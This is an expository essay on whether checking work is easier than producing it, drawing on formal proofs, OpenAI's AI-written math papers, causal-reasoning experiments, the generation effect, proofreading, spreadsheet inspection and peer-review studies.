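The critic's point about security holes applies to much other work. A flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Suppose a hospital's dosage table has 1,000 entries and one is wrong. A pharmacist who hears that entry 412 is wrong can confirm it in a minute. Without the tip, she has a 5% chance of reading the wrong entry if she checks 50 at random. To be sure the table has no errors, she has to check all 1,000.

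Software is harder to check, because nobody can test every input. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and objects to people who conclude from this that reasoning informally about code matters more than testing it. The objection is reasonable, because reading code and seeing nothing wrong doesn't show the absence of bugs either.

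One example is often enough to prove a flaw, such as an input that makes the program fail. A claim that there are no flaws covers every input, and success on one is little evidence about the rest. A proper Sudoku puzzle, for instance, has exactly one solution. Finding a second solution proves that the puzzle is defective, but a checker who has found only one still has to rule out others, and faces Cook's question of how you know whether you have looked hard enough.

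Sometimes a producer can supply a certificate that something does not exist. Suppose someone wants two numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy three conditions:

*x* + 2*y* ≤ 4

2*x* + *y* ≤ 4

*x* + *y* ≥ 3

Adding the first two conditions gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 8, so *x* + *y* can be at most 2⅔, which contradicts the third. By confirming this one addition, a checker can rule out infinitely many candidates without trying any of them.

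A checker can reject a piece of work after finding one serious flaw, but usually she has to decide whether to rely on it, which requires knowing that it has no serious flaws. One commenter on Wentworth's post described a cycle in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports another. The work may improve each time, but the cycle never gives anyone reason to believe that no problems remain. Leike conceded in his talk that an AI assistant might not find all the problems in code, though AI critiques had helped people find more flaws in summaries.

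Catching some flaws is sometimes enough. The critic argued that controls on fraud need only a meaningful probability of catching it, not a very high one. That works when the threat of being caught deters people, but it does not protect a patient whose dose came from the wrong entry.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof is a certificate for a claim that may cover infinitely many cases, but checking the proof can take a lot of work. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, automates much of that work. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal notation, and the program rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. A reader then needs to understand only the technical terms in the theorem's statement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean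 certificate* reports that, for an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, checking the translation into Lean meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

Those statements and the definitions they use need careful reading. Lean will accept a proof that some natural number *n* satisfies *n* − 1 = *n*. In ordinary arithmetic no number does, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The proof is correct, but a reader who didn't know this convention would misunderstand what it proved. Cook thinks people proving the wrong thing is far more likely than a bug in the checker letting a false proof through. He once looked into formally verified software for preventing aircraft collisions and found that its guarantee applied only to two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and the same altitude.

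For the delivery script, a formal specification would have to state which orders count and when the clock starts. The manager would still have to decide whether those choices suited her purpose, but she would find them written down in one place. A comment on Wentworth's later post describes a case where writing down the assumptions might not be enough. If an AI system offered a proof that a certain refrigerator best served a buyer's long-term values, the buyer might not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them were right.

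Formal proofs have traditionally been too tedious and expensive for most purposes, but AI systems can now write them. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and then 17 hours to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). If these figures are right, writing and checking the formal proof took about a fifth as long as finding the solution.

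OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by its AI model on October 6, 2026. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

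Errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Lean catches this kind of sign error, so the faulty steps could not have passed a faithful Lean check. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

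About 2% of the release, 17 manuscripts, had been withdrawn or revised. That figure counts only the faults that someone had found, and mathematicians had read only a small part of the material. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

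Some of the texts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A Lean proof could show that such a result is true without helping anyone understand why.

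Mathematicians who have judged AI-written proofs report similar trouble. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University says the team behind First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, learned in the first round how difficult it can be to check correctness. The systems made mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make, so experience with human errors was a poor guide to where to look. According to the article, the team paid expert graders for a later round, and they met for two days of intensive review. The article puts the usual time for reviewing a mathematical proof at half a year or more, but much of that is probably waiting rather than reading, so it doesn't show how many hours of work a proof takes to check.

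## Experiments on reasoning from effects back to causes

The reconstruction argument depends on the assumption that people find it harder to work back from a result to its cause than to work forwards. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simpler settings. They call inference from a cause to its likely effect *predictive reasoning*, and inference from an effect back to its likely cause *diagnostic reasoning*. An analyst who leaves out cancelled orders and expects the average delivery time to fall is reasoning predictively. A checker who sees an average of 3.4 days and asks which choices led to it is reasoning diagnostically.

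Producers and checkers each reason in both directions, however. A programmer whose script crashes has to diagnose the fault, and a checker may predict what a line of code will do to a duplicated record. Experiments on the two directions can therefore explain only part of any difference between producing and checking.

### The forward direction seems more natural

An early experiment suggested that people trust inferences from cause to effect too much. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1982 that people thought a blue-eyed mother was more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed daughter was to have a blue-eyed mother. The two probabilities should be equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Suppose that in 100 mother-daughter pairs, 30 mothers and 30 daughters have blue eyes, and both do in 18 pairs. Then each probability is 18 out of 30. People were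 also more confident in their judgments when they reasoned from mother to daughter.

As Fernbach and Darlow (2009) explain in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, later theories also held that people overrate forward inferences because they come more easily. To find out whether this was true, they needed a standard for what people ought to say, and they built a model that uses three quantities:

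- *Pc*, the prior probability of the cause, is how likely the cause is before anyone knows whether the effect has occurred.
- *Wc*, the causal power of the cause, is the probability that the cause produces the effect when no other cause is at work.
- *Wa*, the strength of alternative causes, is the probability that the effect occurs without the cause.

The model assumes that the cause and its alternatives act independently. When the cause is present, the effect fails to occur only if the cause and the alternatives all fail, which has probability (1 − *Wc*)(1 − *Wa*). Subtracting this from 1 gives the forward judgment:

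*P(effect given cause) = Wc + Wa − WcWa*

The backward judgment comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

*P(cause given effect) = 1 − (1 − Pc)Wa / (PcWc + Wa − PcWcWa)*

The denominator of the fraction is the overall probability of the effect, and (1 − *Pc*)*Wa* is the probability that the cause is absent and the effect occurs anyway. The backward judgment needs one more quantity than the forward one, the prior *Pc*, because someone who already knows that the cause is present doesn't need to know how common it is.

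As an example of the second formula, suppose *Pc* is 0.5, *Wc* is 0.8 and *Wa* is 0.1. Of 100 cases, 50 have the cause, and the effect occurs in 82% of those, or 41. The effect also occurs in 5 of the 50 cases without the cause. The cause is therefore present in 41 of the 46 cases with the effect, or 89%. If *Wa* rises to 0.5, the effect occurs in 45 of the cases with the cause and 25 of those without it, so the backward value falls to 45 out of 70, or 64%.

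| *Pc* | *Wc* | *Wa* | Effect given cause | Cause given effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

When alternative causes are stronger, the effect is more likely but is weaker evidence for any one cause. For instance, a plausible delivery figure is weak evidence of a sound script if many unsound scripts would produce a similar figure. In the last row, the cause is rarer, which leaves the forward value unchanged but nearly halves the backward value.

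The model also shows that it can be reasonable to rate a forward inference above a backward one. According to one of the later theories, people find it more convincing to infer that lions have a property because hyenas do than the reverse, since the property could pass up the food chain. If lions could also get it from other animals, finding it in a lion would be weak evidence that hyenas have it, so people would be right to treat the two inferences differently.

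### What people get right in each direction

To test the model, Fernbach and Darlow came up with 20 pairs, each made up of a cause and something it affects, such as a mother and her newborn baby. They wrote 40 arguments, two for each pair, one about a property with weak alternative causes and one about a property with strong alternatives. For example, almost nothing except the mother's addiction could explain a newborn's drug addiction, while a newborn's dark skin could come from the father.

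The 180 participants, most of them recruited online, rated likelihoods from 0 to 100. Some ratings were forward or backward judgments, and others were estimates of *Pc*, *Wc* or *Wa*, so the researchers could calculate which judgments people's own beliefs implied. They left out five participants who gave the same answer to every question.

Diagnostic judgments averaged 81.7 when the alternatives were weak and 58.5 when they were strong, close to the 79 and 61 the model implied. Forward judgments averaged 69.6 with weak alternatives and 75.3 with strong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model implied 77 and 85, so people's forward judgments were too low. They closely matched the ratings of *Wc* alone, as if people had forgotten that something else might also produce the effect.

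This contradicts the older view that people overestimate forward inferences. Because each participant answered only one question about each argument, the researchers had to combine different people's answers to calculate what the model implied. They report the same pattern in a second version, in which each participant answered all the questions.

Fernbach, Darlow and Steven Sloman then tested the neglect of alternatives more directly in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*. They asked 265 mental health practitioners either how likely a patient with a disorder was to have a certain symptom, or how likely a patient with the symptom was to have the disorder. The next day, the practitioners answered again, this time knowing that the patient had no other condition that could cause the symptom. That information should make the symptom less likely and the disorder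 more likely. On a ten-point scale, the average rating for the symptom hardly changed, from 6.9 to 6.8, while the average rating for the disorder rose from 5.9 to 6.7.

This suggests that the backward question has an advantage in checking. A programmer who asks whether correct code will pass the tests can answer without considering how faulty code might pass, but a checker who asks whether the code is correct, given that the tests passed, has to consider it. If the result carries over to code, people who ask the second question should be more likely to think of other explanations for the passing tests. A programmer could also ask it about her own work.

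This result may not carry over to checking someone else's work. The participants judged short scenarios about familiar matters, where they could easily think of alternative causes. A checker who doesn't know that a script could count duplicates twice can't consider that possibility, whether she reasons from causes to effects or from effects to causes.

### How much more the backward direction costs

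Fernbach (2010), in his thesis *Causal Models in Prediction and Diagnosis*, concluded that diagnosis is slower and harder than prediction, and that people become capable of it later in development. He also called prediction "myopic" because people fail to think of relevant alternative causes. The extra effort of diagnosis therefore seems to lead to a more complete judgment.

Reasoning from effect to cause can be only slightly slower than reasoning from cause to effect. In *Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood* (2010), Fernbach and Darlow timed 95 students making forward and backward judgments about 16 scenarios. In one scenario, the forward judgment was how likely John was to have done well on a test if he had studied hard, and the backward judgment was how likely he was to have studied hard if he had done well. Forward judgments took 5.88 seconds on average and backward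 ones 6.21, a difference of about 6%. Those times include reading the question and typing a number, so the percentage difference in thinking time alone was probably larger.

Backward judgments took slightly longer when the effect had many possible causes (6.32 seconds) than when it had few (6.09), although this difference was only borderline significant. The number of possible causes made no detectable difference to forward judgments. This fits the idea that people compare causes only when they reason backwards. However, forward judgments were faster for strong causes (5.71 seconds) than for weak ones (6.05). That difference is as large as the gap between forward and backward judgments, so in this experiment the choice of scenario affected speed about as much as the direction of reasoning did.

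A gap of a third of a second is too small to make checking a script harder than writing one. The gap might grow when a checker has to recover a chain of dependent choices, but the experiment did not test this because every question involved a single step.

Fernbach and Darlow offer a tentative explanation for both the extra effort and the extra care. People mostly know how causes produce effects, so they can answer a forward question almost directly. Ignoring other possible causes often changes that answer very little. In the first row of the table above, it would change the answer only from 0.82 to 0.80. But ignoring them in a backward question would make the answer always 1, because if nothing else could produce the effect, the cause must be present. People therefore have to compare possible causes. If this is right, a checker cannot remove the extra effort without losing the extra care,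 because both come from that comparison.

### Forgetting how common the cause is

People can still make serious mistakes when reasoning from effects back to causes, particularly when they have to combine numbers. Johnson and Tubau's (2015) review, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describes a well-known problem that researchers gave to physicians. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The physicians had to estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease.

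The answer is about 2%. If the test detects every real case, among 1,000 people it will be positive for the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy. Only 18% of the physicians got this right, while 45% answered 95%, apparently ignoring how rare the disease was (*Pc* in the model).

Fernbach and Darlow's participants probably did better because they could use what they already knew about mothers and babies instead of unfamiliar figures. Similarly, an editor who has worked with a writer for years knows which mistakes to expect, but someone checking the output of a new AI system has little idea how common any particular mistake is. She may also misread an automatic warning. If one script in 1,000 has a certain fault and a test wrongly flags 5% of sound scripts, about 50 of every 51 warnings will be false alarms.

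The way a problem is presented can greatly affect how many people solve it. When researchers described the disease problem using counts of people instead of percentages, 72% of participants in one study solved it. Johnson and Tubau report that in another set of problems, the success rate was near 50% with counts and 16% with probabilities. Counts leave the reader with less arithmetic and make it clearer which people belong to which group. Participants given counts still had to reason from an effect back to its cause, so the direction of reasoning did not cause all the difficulty of the original problem.

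### Finding the fault in a system

Some checking is more like debugging than like making a single probability judgment, because the checker has to gather evidence and decide where to look next. Shreeves, Gugerty and Moore (2020), in *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, studied this kind of search with 279 participants across three studies. Participants saw a network of water tanks connected by pipes. Clean water flowed in, but some came out rusty because one tank was rusty inside. A typical problem had 25 to 35 tanks that might be at fault.

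Participants could test a pipe for an imaginary $10 or inspect a tank for $80, and each check also involved a short delay. The researchers told them to keep the spending and delays down. Many people would trace the rusty water upstream and consider every tank that fed into it, which the researchers call *backtracking*. This works, but it ignores the outlets where the water was clean. Someone who uses *elimination* also rules out every tank upstream of a clean outlet, since a rusty tank there would have made the water rusty. Another efficient approach, *inference to the best explanation*, is to look for the fewest faults that would explain all the rusty water.

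Most participants backtracked. Those who consistently used elimination or inference to the best explanation needed fewer tests but took longer over each test. In every study, two of the problems could be solved without testing any pipes, because the pattern of clean and rusty outlets was enough to identify the tank. People who scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, which measure reasoning with unfamiliar material, were more likely to use the efficient strategies.

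This qualifies the encouraging result about diagnostic judgments, because people may weigh alternative causes well when there are only a few but fail to use helpful evidence when there are dozens. A checker who finds a strange figure in a report might likewise trace it back line by line and overlook the evidence in the correct figures. For example, if one courier's delivery times match that courier's own records, the steps that all orders pass through are probably sound, and she can concentrate on the steps that treat other couriers differently.

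The tank problem was easier than most checking because the participants knew that there was exactly one fault and that it would always show in the water downstream. A checker usually doesn't know whether the work contains a fault, and some faults affect the result only occasionally. Shreeves and colleagues didn't ask anyone to design a network, so their studies compare ways of diagnosing a fault but don't compare diagnosis with production.

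### Reading an AI model's reasoning text

Many AI models write a series of reasoning steps before they answer. This text looks like the record of choices that a finished piece of work usually lacks. If readers could tell from it which steps led to which, they would have much less to reconstruct.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier steps in a model's reasoning text influenced a later one. They treated each sentence as a step. They counted an earlier sentence as influencing a later one if removing only that earlier sentence makes the model write something with a different meaning at the later point. The definition excludes the sentence immediately before the later one, because a model that loses its last sentence would write it again.

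The researchers tested two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 simple school math problems that both solved correctly. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model continue from the shortened text. They turned off the random variation in the models' output so that only the deletion could change what came next. Another AI model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as influence and 8 or more as no influence, and discarded the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found that the rating model had judged all of them accurately.

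Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the problem and the reasoning text up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model wrote when the correct sentence was missing.

The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a technical education or experience with reasoning text did no better than others, and slower answers were no more likely to be right. Accuracy depended heavily on the model, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests its text led readers towards the wrong sentences.

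Agreement among readers was also a poor guide to the right answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on ten of them (40%). Guessing would get about six right, so this is at most weak evidence that the popular answer was better than a guess. The abstract of the latest version gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions, but the introduction, results and discussion all give 40%.

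### Knowing what caused a step and knowing whether it is right

One question shows why a low score in this test need not make someone a poor checker. It asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass costing 60% of that. The model calculated that a discounted glass cost $3, a pair $8 and eight pairs $64. It then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total. Most participants thought the sentence depended on the line that worked out the $3.

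A reader couldn't work out from the arithmetic why the model paused, but a checker can confirm each calculation and accept $64 without knowing the reason. Similarly, a mathematician may judge a proof valid without knowing what caused a model to write any of its lines. The experiment measured how well people can trace causes inside a model, and its participants never had to decide whether an answer was correct.

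The deletion test can also make a fact look unimportant when the text repeats it. In a problem about sheep in three cities, most participants thought a calculation depended on the first line stating that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. Removing that line did not change the calculation, perhaps because a later line repeated the fact. A participant who understood the logic perfectly could therefore still give the wrong answer.

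Levy and colleagues mention other limits, including that the problems were easy, that they used only two models, and that they divided the text into sentences. The experiment also didn't compare AI reasoning with reasoning written by people, so it can't show whether AI reasoning text is harder to interpret than a colleague's notes.

Some of the difficulty may come from the text rather than its readers. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge which steps in a reasoning text mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped a great deal when the final answer was wrong, but when the answer was right, the trained model was still far from that limit. The researchers conclude that the text reveals only part of what made a step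 important. Even a more careful reader may be unable to recover the rest.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning text, which represents how the model reached its answer, from valid reasoning text. Someone who needs only this answer can rely on a valid argument even if it isn't faithful. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next task, because checking written steps that played no part in producing the answer reveals little about how the model will behave on that task.

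*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that reasoning text can be accurate or faithful and still make it hard for users to find an error or judge how much it affects the answer. A checker with a complete record of fifty steps still has to find the one that went wrong.

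## Experiments that compare makers with outside checkers

Even with a full record of the steps, a checker may know less than the producer, because people may learn things by making something that they don't learn by reading it. Feng and Liu take this for granted when they assume that writing a script gives the writer an understanding of it with no extra effort. Psychologists have studied the idea for decades, mostly with material far simpler than a script.

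### What people learn by making

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better after producing it than after reading it. In the first of their five experiments, 24 students each worked through 100 cards. Half saw a word and the first letter of a second word, and had to supply the second word by following a rule. If the rule was "synonym" and the card showed "rapid" and "f", the answer was "fast". The other half only had to read the full pair, "rapid" and "fast". Everyone said both words aloud.

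The rule and the letter left the students almost no choice of words, so both groups ended up with the same ones. Otherwise, students might have picked words they would have remembered anyway.

The students then had to recognise the second word of each pair among three options, where guessing would give 33%. Those who had produced the words scored higher than those who had not, by an estimated 15 percentage points or so based on the published statistics, and were more confident about their correct answers. It made no difference whether students had four seconds for each card or set their own pace.

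The effect also appeared when each student produced some words and read others, when students didn't know a test was coming, and when they had to recall the words instead of recognising them. In the last experiment, students recalled an average of 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read over five rounds of study and testing.

The benefit may not extend to everything the producer works with. In an experiment with rhyming pairs, students were clearly better at recognising the words they had produced, but had no reliable advantage for the words already printed on the same cards. A similar experiment on recall was inconclusive. If the first result holds for larger pieces of work, the analyst who wrote the delivery script would remember the shop's request less well than his own decision to report the mean.

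Across 126 articles published between 1978 and 2019, people remembered material they had produced about 10 percentage points better than material they had read. The advantage was smaller in studies with larger samples, and correcting for this reduces it to about 8 points. Harder production tasks gave no more benefit than easy ones, so the extra effort of producing doesn't seem to explain the effect. Producing meaningless strings of letters gave no benefit. In some experiments, people gained more when they had more freedom over what to produce. This gives some support to the reconstruction argument, since a producer making a choice has much more freedom than a student who sees "rapid" and "f" and has to come up with "fast".

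The effect also appears with whole texts. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) combined earlier studies and found that people learned more from texts they had helped to produce than from texts they had only read. The average difference was 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical producer ahead of about two-thirds of the readers. Extra time spent on the text did not explain the difference. However, the producers filled in missing letters or put jumbled sentences in order, so they did not decide what the text should say.

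The benefit of producing something seems to depend on what the task makes people think about. Schindler and Richter (2025), in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, describe a theory that producing helps only when it prompts thinking that the text would not have prompted. Readers of a story already connect one event with the next, so sorting its sentences should add little. Readers of a textbook tend to focus on separate facts, so sorting the sentences makes them work out how the facts fit together. For textbook-style material, the average benefit of sorting sentences was 0.77 standard deviations, although some experiments found no benefit over reading. If the theory is right, a checker could gain some of the maker's knowledge by producing part of the work herself, for example by deciding how a script should treat cancelled orders before she looks at how it does.

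The researchers measured memory and learning. Nobody had to find an error, so none of this research compares checking with producing, or checking one's own work with checking someone else's. A producer who remembers her decisions has less to reconstruct when she checks her work, but she may also rely on her memory when she should be looking at the page.

### When reading teaches more than making

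Students often learn with less effort by reading a finished solution than by finding one. John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported this in 1985 in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, which the researcher Andy Matuschak believes was the first paper to propose the effect. Four of their five experiments compared students who studied worked examples with students who solved conventional problems.

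Suppose a student has to solve *a*(*b* + *x*) = *c* for *x*. The worked example takes two steps:

*b* + *x* = *c*/*a*

*x* = *c*/*a* − *b*

A novice without the example may try several moves before finding one that helps. She has to keep the goal in mind, compare it with what she has so far and look for a move that reduces the difference. She may reach the answer but have little attention left to notice the pattern of undoing the multiplication and then the addition.

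Students took much less time to study the examples than to solve the problems. They then solved similar new problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The advantage was limited to problems with the same structure as the examples, so the students seem to have learned a method for one kind of equation rather than algebra in general.

The students who read the solutions spent less time and learned more, which is evidence against any general claim that producing something is easier than understanding what someone else has produced. They avoided the search described earlier, which can be most of the work for a novice.

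The generation effect doesn't contradict this, because the students in that research hardly had to search. In Slamecka and Graf's first experiment, the typical student got only 6% of the words wrong. Producing something may teach more than reading it when the task is fairly easy for the producer, and less when she spends most of her time stuck.

Likourezos and Kalyuga call the evidence for worked examples overwhelming for novices, but they also describe an *expertise reversal effect*, in which the advantage fades as learners gain knowledge and can become a disadvantage. The usual explanation is that experienced learners already have a method, so they learn little from the example and have to spend effort matching its steps to their own. Checkers do similar work when they compare a producer's choices with the ones they would have made.

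The reversal fits the suggestion that experts lose more than novices when they have to read work they could have produced. However, the reversal concerns how much people learn, and an expert who learns nothing from a solution may still see immediately that it is right.

Research on worked examples compares studying finished solutions with solving problems oneself, and it measures both time and later errors. But reading the examples differed from checking them, because the students could assume that every step was correct, while a checker has to find out whether it is. A novice who learns from a correct solution in a minute might learn just as readily from an incorrect one.

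### Who finds more errors

Research on proofreading has compared checking one's own work with checking someone else's. In one pair of experiments, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Later, some proofread their own essay, while others proofread another student's, either without having seen it before or after getting to know an error-free version. A typical error was "like" for "life" in "The best part of student like is socializing."

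Students who proofread their own essays 20 minutes after writing them found fewer errors than other students found in essays they had never seen. Students who had read a clean version of someone else's essay before proofreading it found more errors than those who had not, so familiarity alone did not explain the writers' disadvantage. Results from a two-week gap between writing and proofreading suggested that the disadvantage came from extreme familiarity rather than from authorship itself.

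A reader who knows roughly what a sentence should say may notice more easily when a word doesn't fit. A writer who has just composed the sentence may expect it so strongly that she sees "life" where the page has "like". If so, some familiarity helps a checker but too much hurts, which would explain the mixed results on familiarity mentioned earlier.

In these proofreading experiments, outside checkers missed fewer errors than the writers did. But a reader can correct "student like" without knowing why the writer chose the topic or what she left out. The results are therefore weak evidence about errors that a checker can find only by reconstructing the producer's choices.

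An experiment on reasoning comes closer to that kind of error. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve logic problems and give an argument for each answer. When given a chance to reconsider, fewer than 15% changed their minds. The participants then saw the problems again, with the answers and arguments of people who supposedly disagreed with them.

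In one of these problems, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's. Among the people who did not notice the switch, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong than if it was right, so they weren't simply dismissing whatever a stranger said. They judged the argument more accurately when they thought it was someone else's.

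The effect may be weaker in the population as a whole. Discover magazine pointed out that about half the participants noticed the switch and that the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the logic problems, so the rest may have been paying less attention to the problems or to their own answers. If half noticed, the 57% of the rest who rejected their own argument made up about 28% of all participants. Nobody knows how the participants who noticed would have judged their arguments if they had not recognised them.

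Besides attributing the argument to someone else, the switch led participants to believe that they had given a different answer, so they had a rival position to defend. Someone checking a colleague's script often has no answer of her own and may have less reason to look for faults.

Distrusting the author doesn't seem to produce the same improvement. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their verdicts. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not the verdict they reach with a given amount of effort. In their example, a competent audience finds a proof just as convincing from a scoundrel as from an honest person. On this view, telling reviewers to distrust a producer would help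 only if it made them read more carefully.

Trouche and colleagues compared how people judged the same argument when they knew it was their own and when they thought it was someone else's. Like the proofreading experiments, theirs measured whether people caught mistakes, not how long they took or how tired they became. People who thought they were judging someone else's argument had still produced it themselves, so they kept any knowledge they had gained by doing so. The result is good evidence that believing work is their own makes people lenient, but it doesn't show how well a real outsider would do without the author's knowledge.

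A real outsider can do better on some errors and worse on others in the same piece of work. Suppose a line in the analyst's script is meant to remove orders marked "canceled", but the shop's system spells the word "cancelled", so the line removes nothing. The analyst remembers dealing with cancelled orders, so when he rereads the line he sees what he meant it to do. A colleague without that memory has to look at what the line does, and may notice the spelling when she compares it with the data.

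Suppose the script also leaves out every order from the third of March. The colleague may report this as a mistake, because nothing in the file explains it. The analyst remembers that the warehouse was testing its system that day and that the orders weren't real. He can rely on his memory instead of the script, which helps him here but hurt him with the cancelled orders. If the test was actually on the fourth of March, neither of them is likely to notice the error.

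### How many errors survive checking

An outsider may catch more errors than the author and still miss many. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii studied how people make and check spreadsheets, where one wrong formula can change the final figure.

In work published with Ralph Sprague in 1998, Panko had students build a spreadsheet to prepare a bid for building a wall, a simple task that required almost no specialist knowledge. Even so, 35% of the undergraduates' spreadsheets were wrong, and about 2% of their cells contained an error.

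For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 undergraduates to find them. Students working alone found 63% of the errors on average. They then worked in groups of three, which found 83%.

The 2% error rate is a share of all cells, while the 37% of errors that the inspectors missed is a share of only the wrong cells, so comparing them doesn't show that the students were much worse at checking than at building. If 2% of cells are wrong and an inspector finds 63% of the errors, about 0.7% of all cells are still wrong afterwards.

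Even that lower rate is a problem in a large spreadsheet. Suppose a spreadsheet has 150 cells, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that every cell is correct is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. If one inspector has a 63% chance of finding each error, and the author properly corrects the errors found, the chance rises to about 33%. At the groups' rate of 83%, it rises to about 60%. A careful inspector working alone could reasonably believe she had found most of the errors and still, more often than not, pass on a spreadsheet with a mistake in it.

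The groups' result also suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same errors. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, at least one of them would find it 95% of the time. The groups found only 83% of the errors. Some errors are probably hard for almost everyone to see, so adding another reviewer helps less than the individual rate implies.

Panko's inspectors checked a spreadsheet they had not built, but he didn't compare them with the person who had built it. The building and inspection figures also come from different tasks, so they can't show whether an hour of inspection leaves fewer errors in a spreadsheet than an hour spent building a new one. The experiments do measure the errors that inspectors missed, which either comparison would need.

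Experienced checkers can miss an even larger share when the work is more complicated. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with planted errors to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each of the three test papers contained nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

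Even if two reviewers never found the same error, together they would have found only about five of the nine errors in the first paper. Journals often rely on two or three reviewers, so they could easily publish some major errors.

The average is low partly because journals let reviewers who find one fatal flaw recommend rejection without listing the others. One planted error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can undermine a whole trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors overall. Stopping early therefore can't explain all the missed errors, because many of the reviewers who missed the most had not found a reason to stop.

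Schroter and colleagues measured how many errors outside checkers missed, but they had no comparison group of authors and didn't ask anyone to design a trial. Their result shows that expertise doesn't make checking reliable at the standard reviewers usually apply, but not that the reviewers would have made fewer errors if they had run the study themselves.

### How mathematicians check a proof

Mathematicians have a stricter standard than most reviewers, since one false step can invalidate a proof. If any checkers have to rebuild the producer's reasoning in full, mathematicians are probably among them.

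For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber, a researcher in mathematics education, observed eight mathematicians as they decided whether arguments were valid proofs, then interviewed them about how they had decided. They sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of a step, sometimes convinced themselves with an informal argument, and sometimes tried examples.

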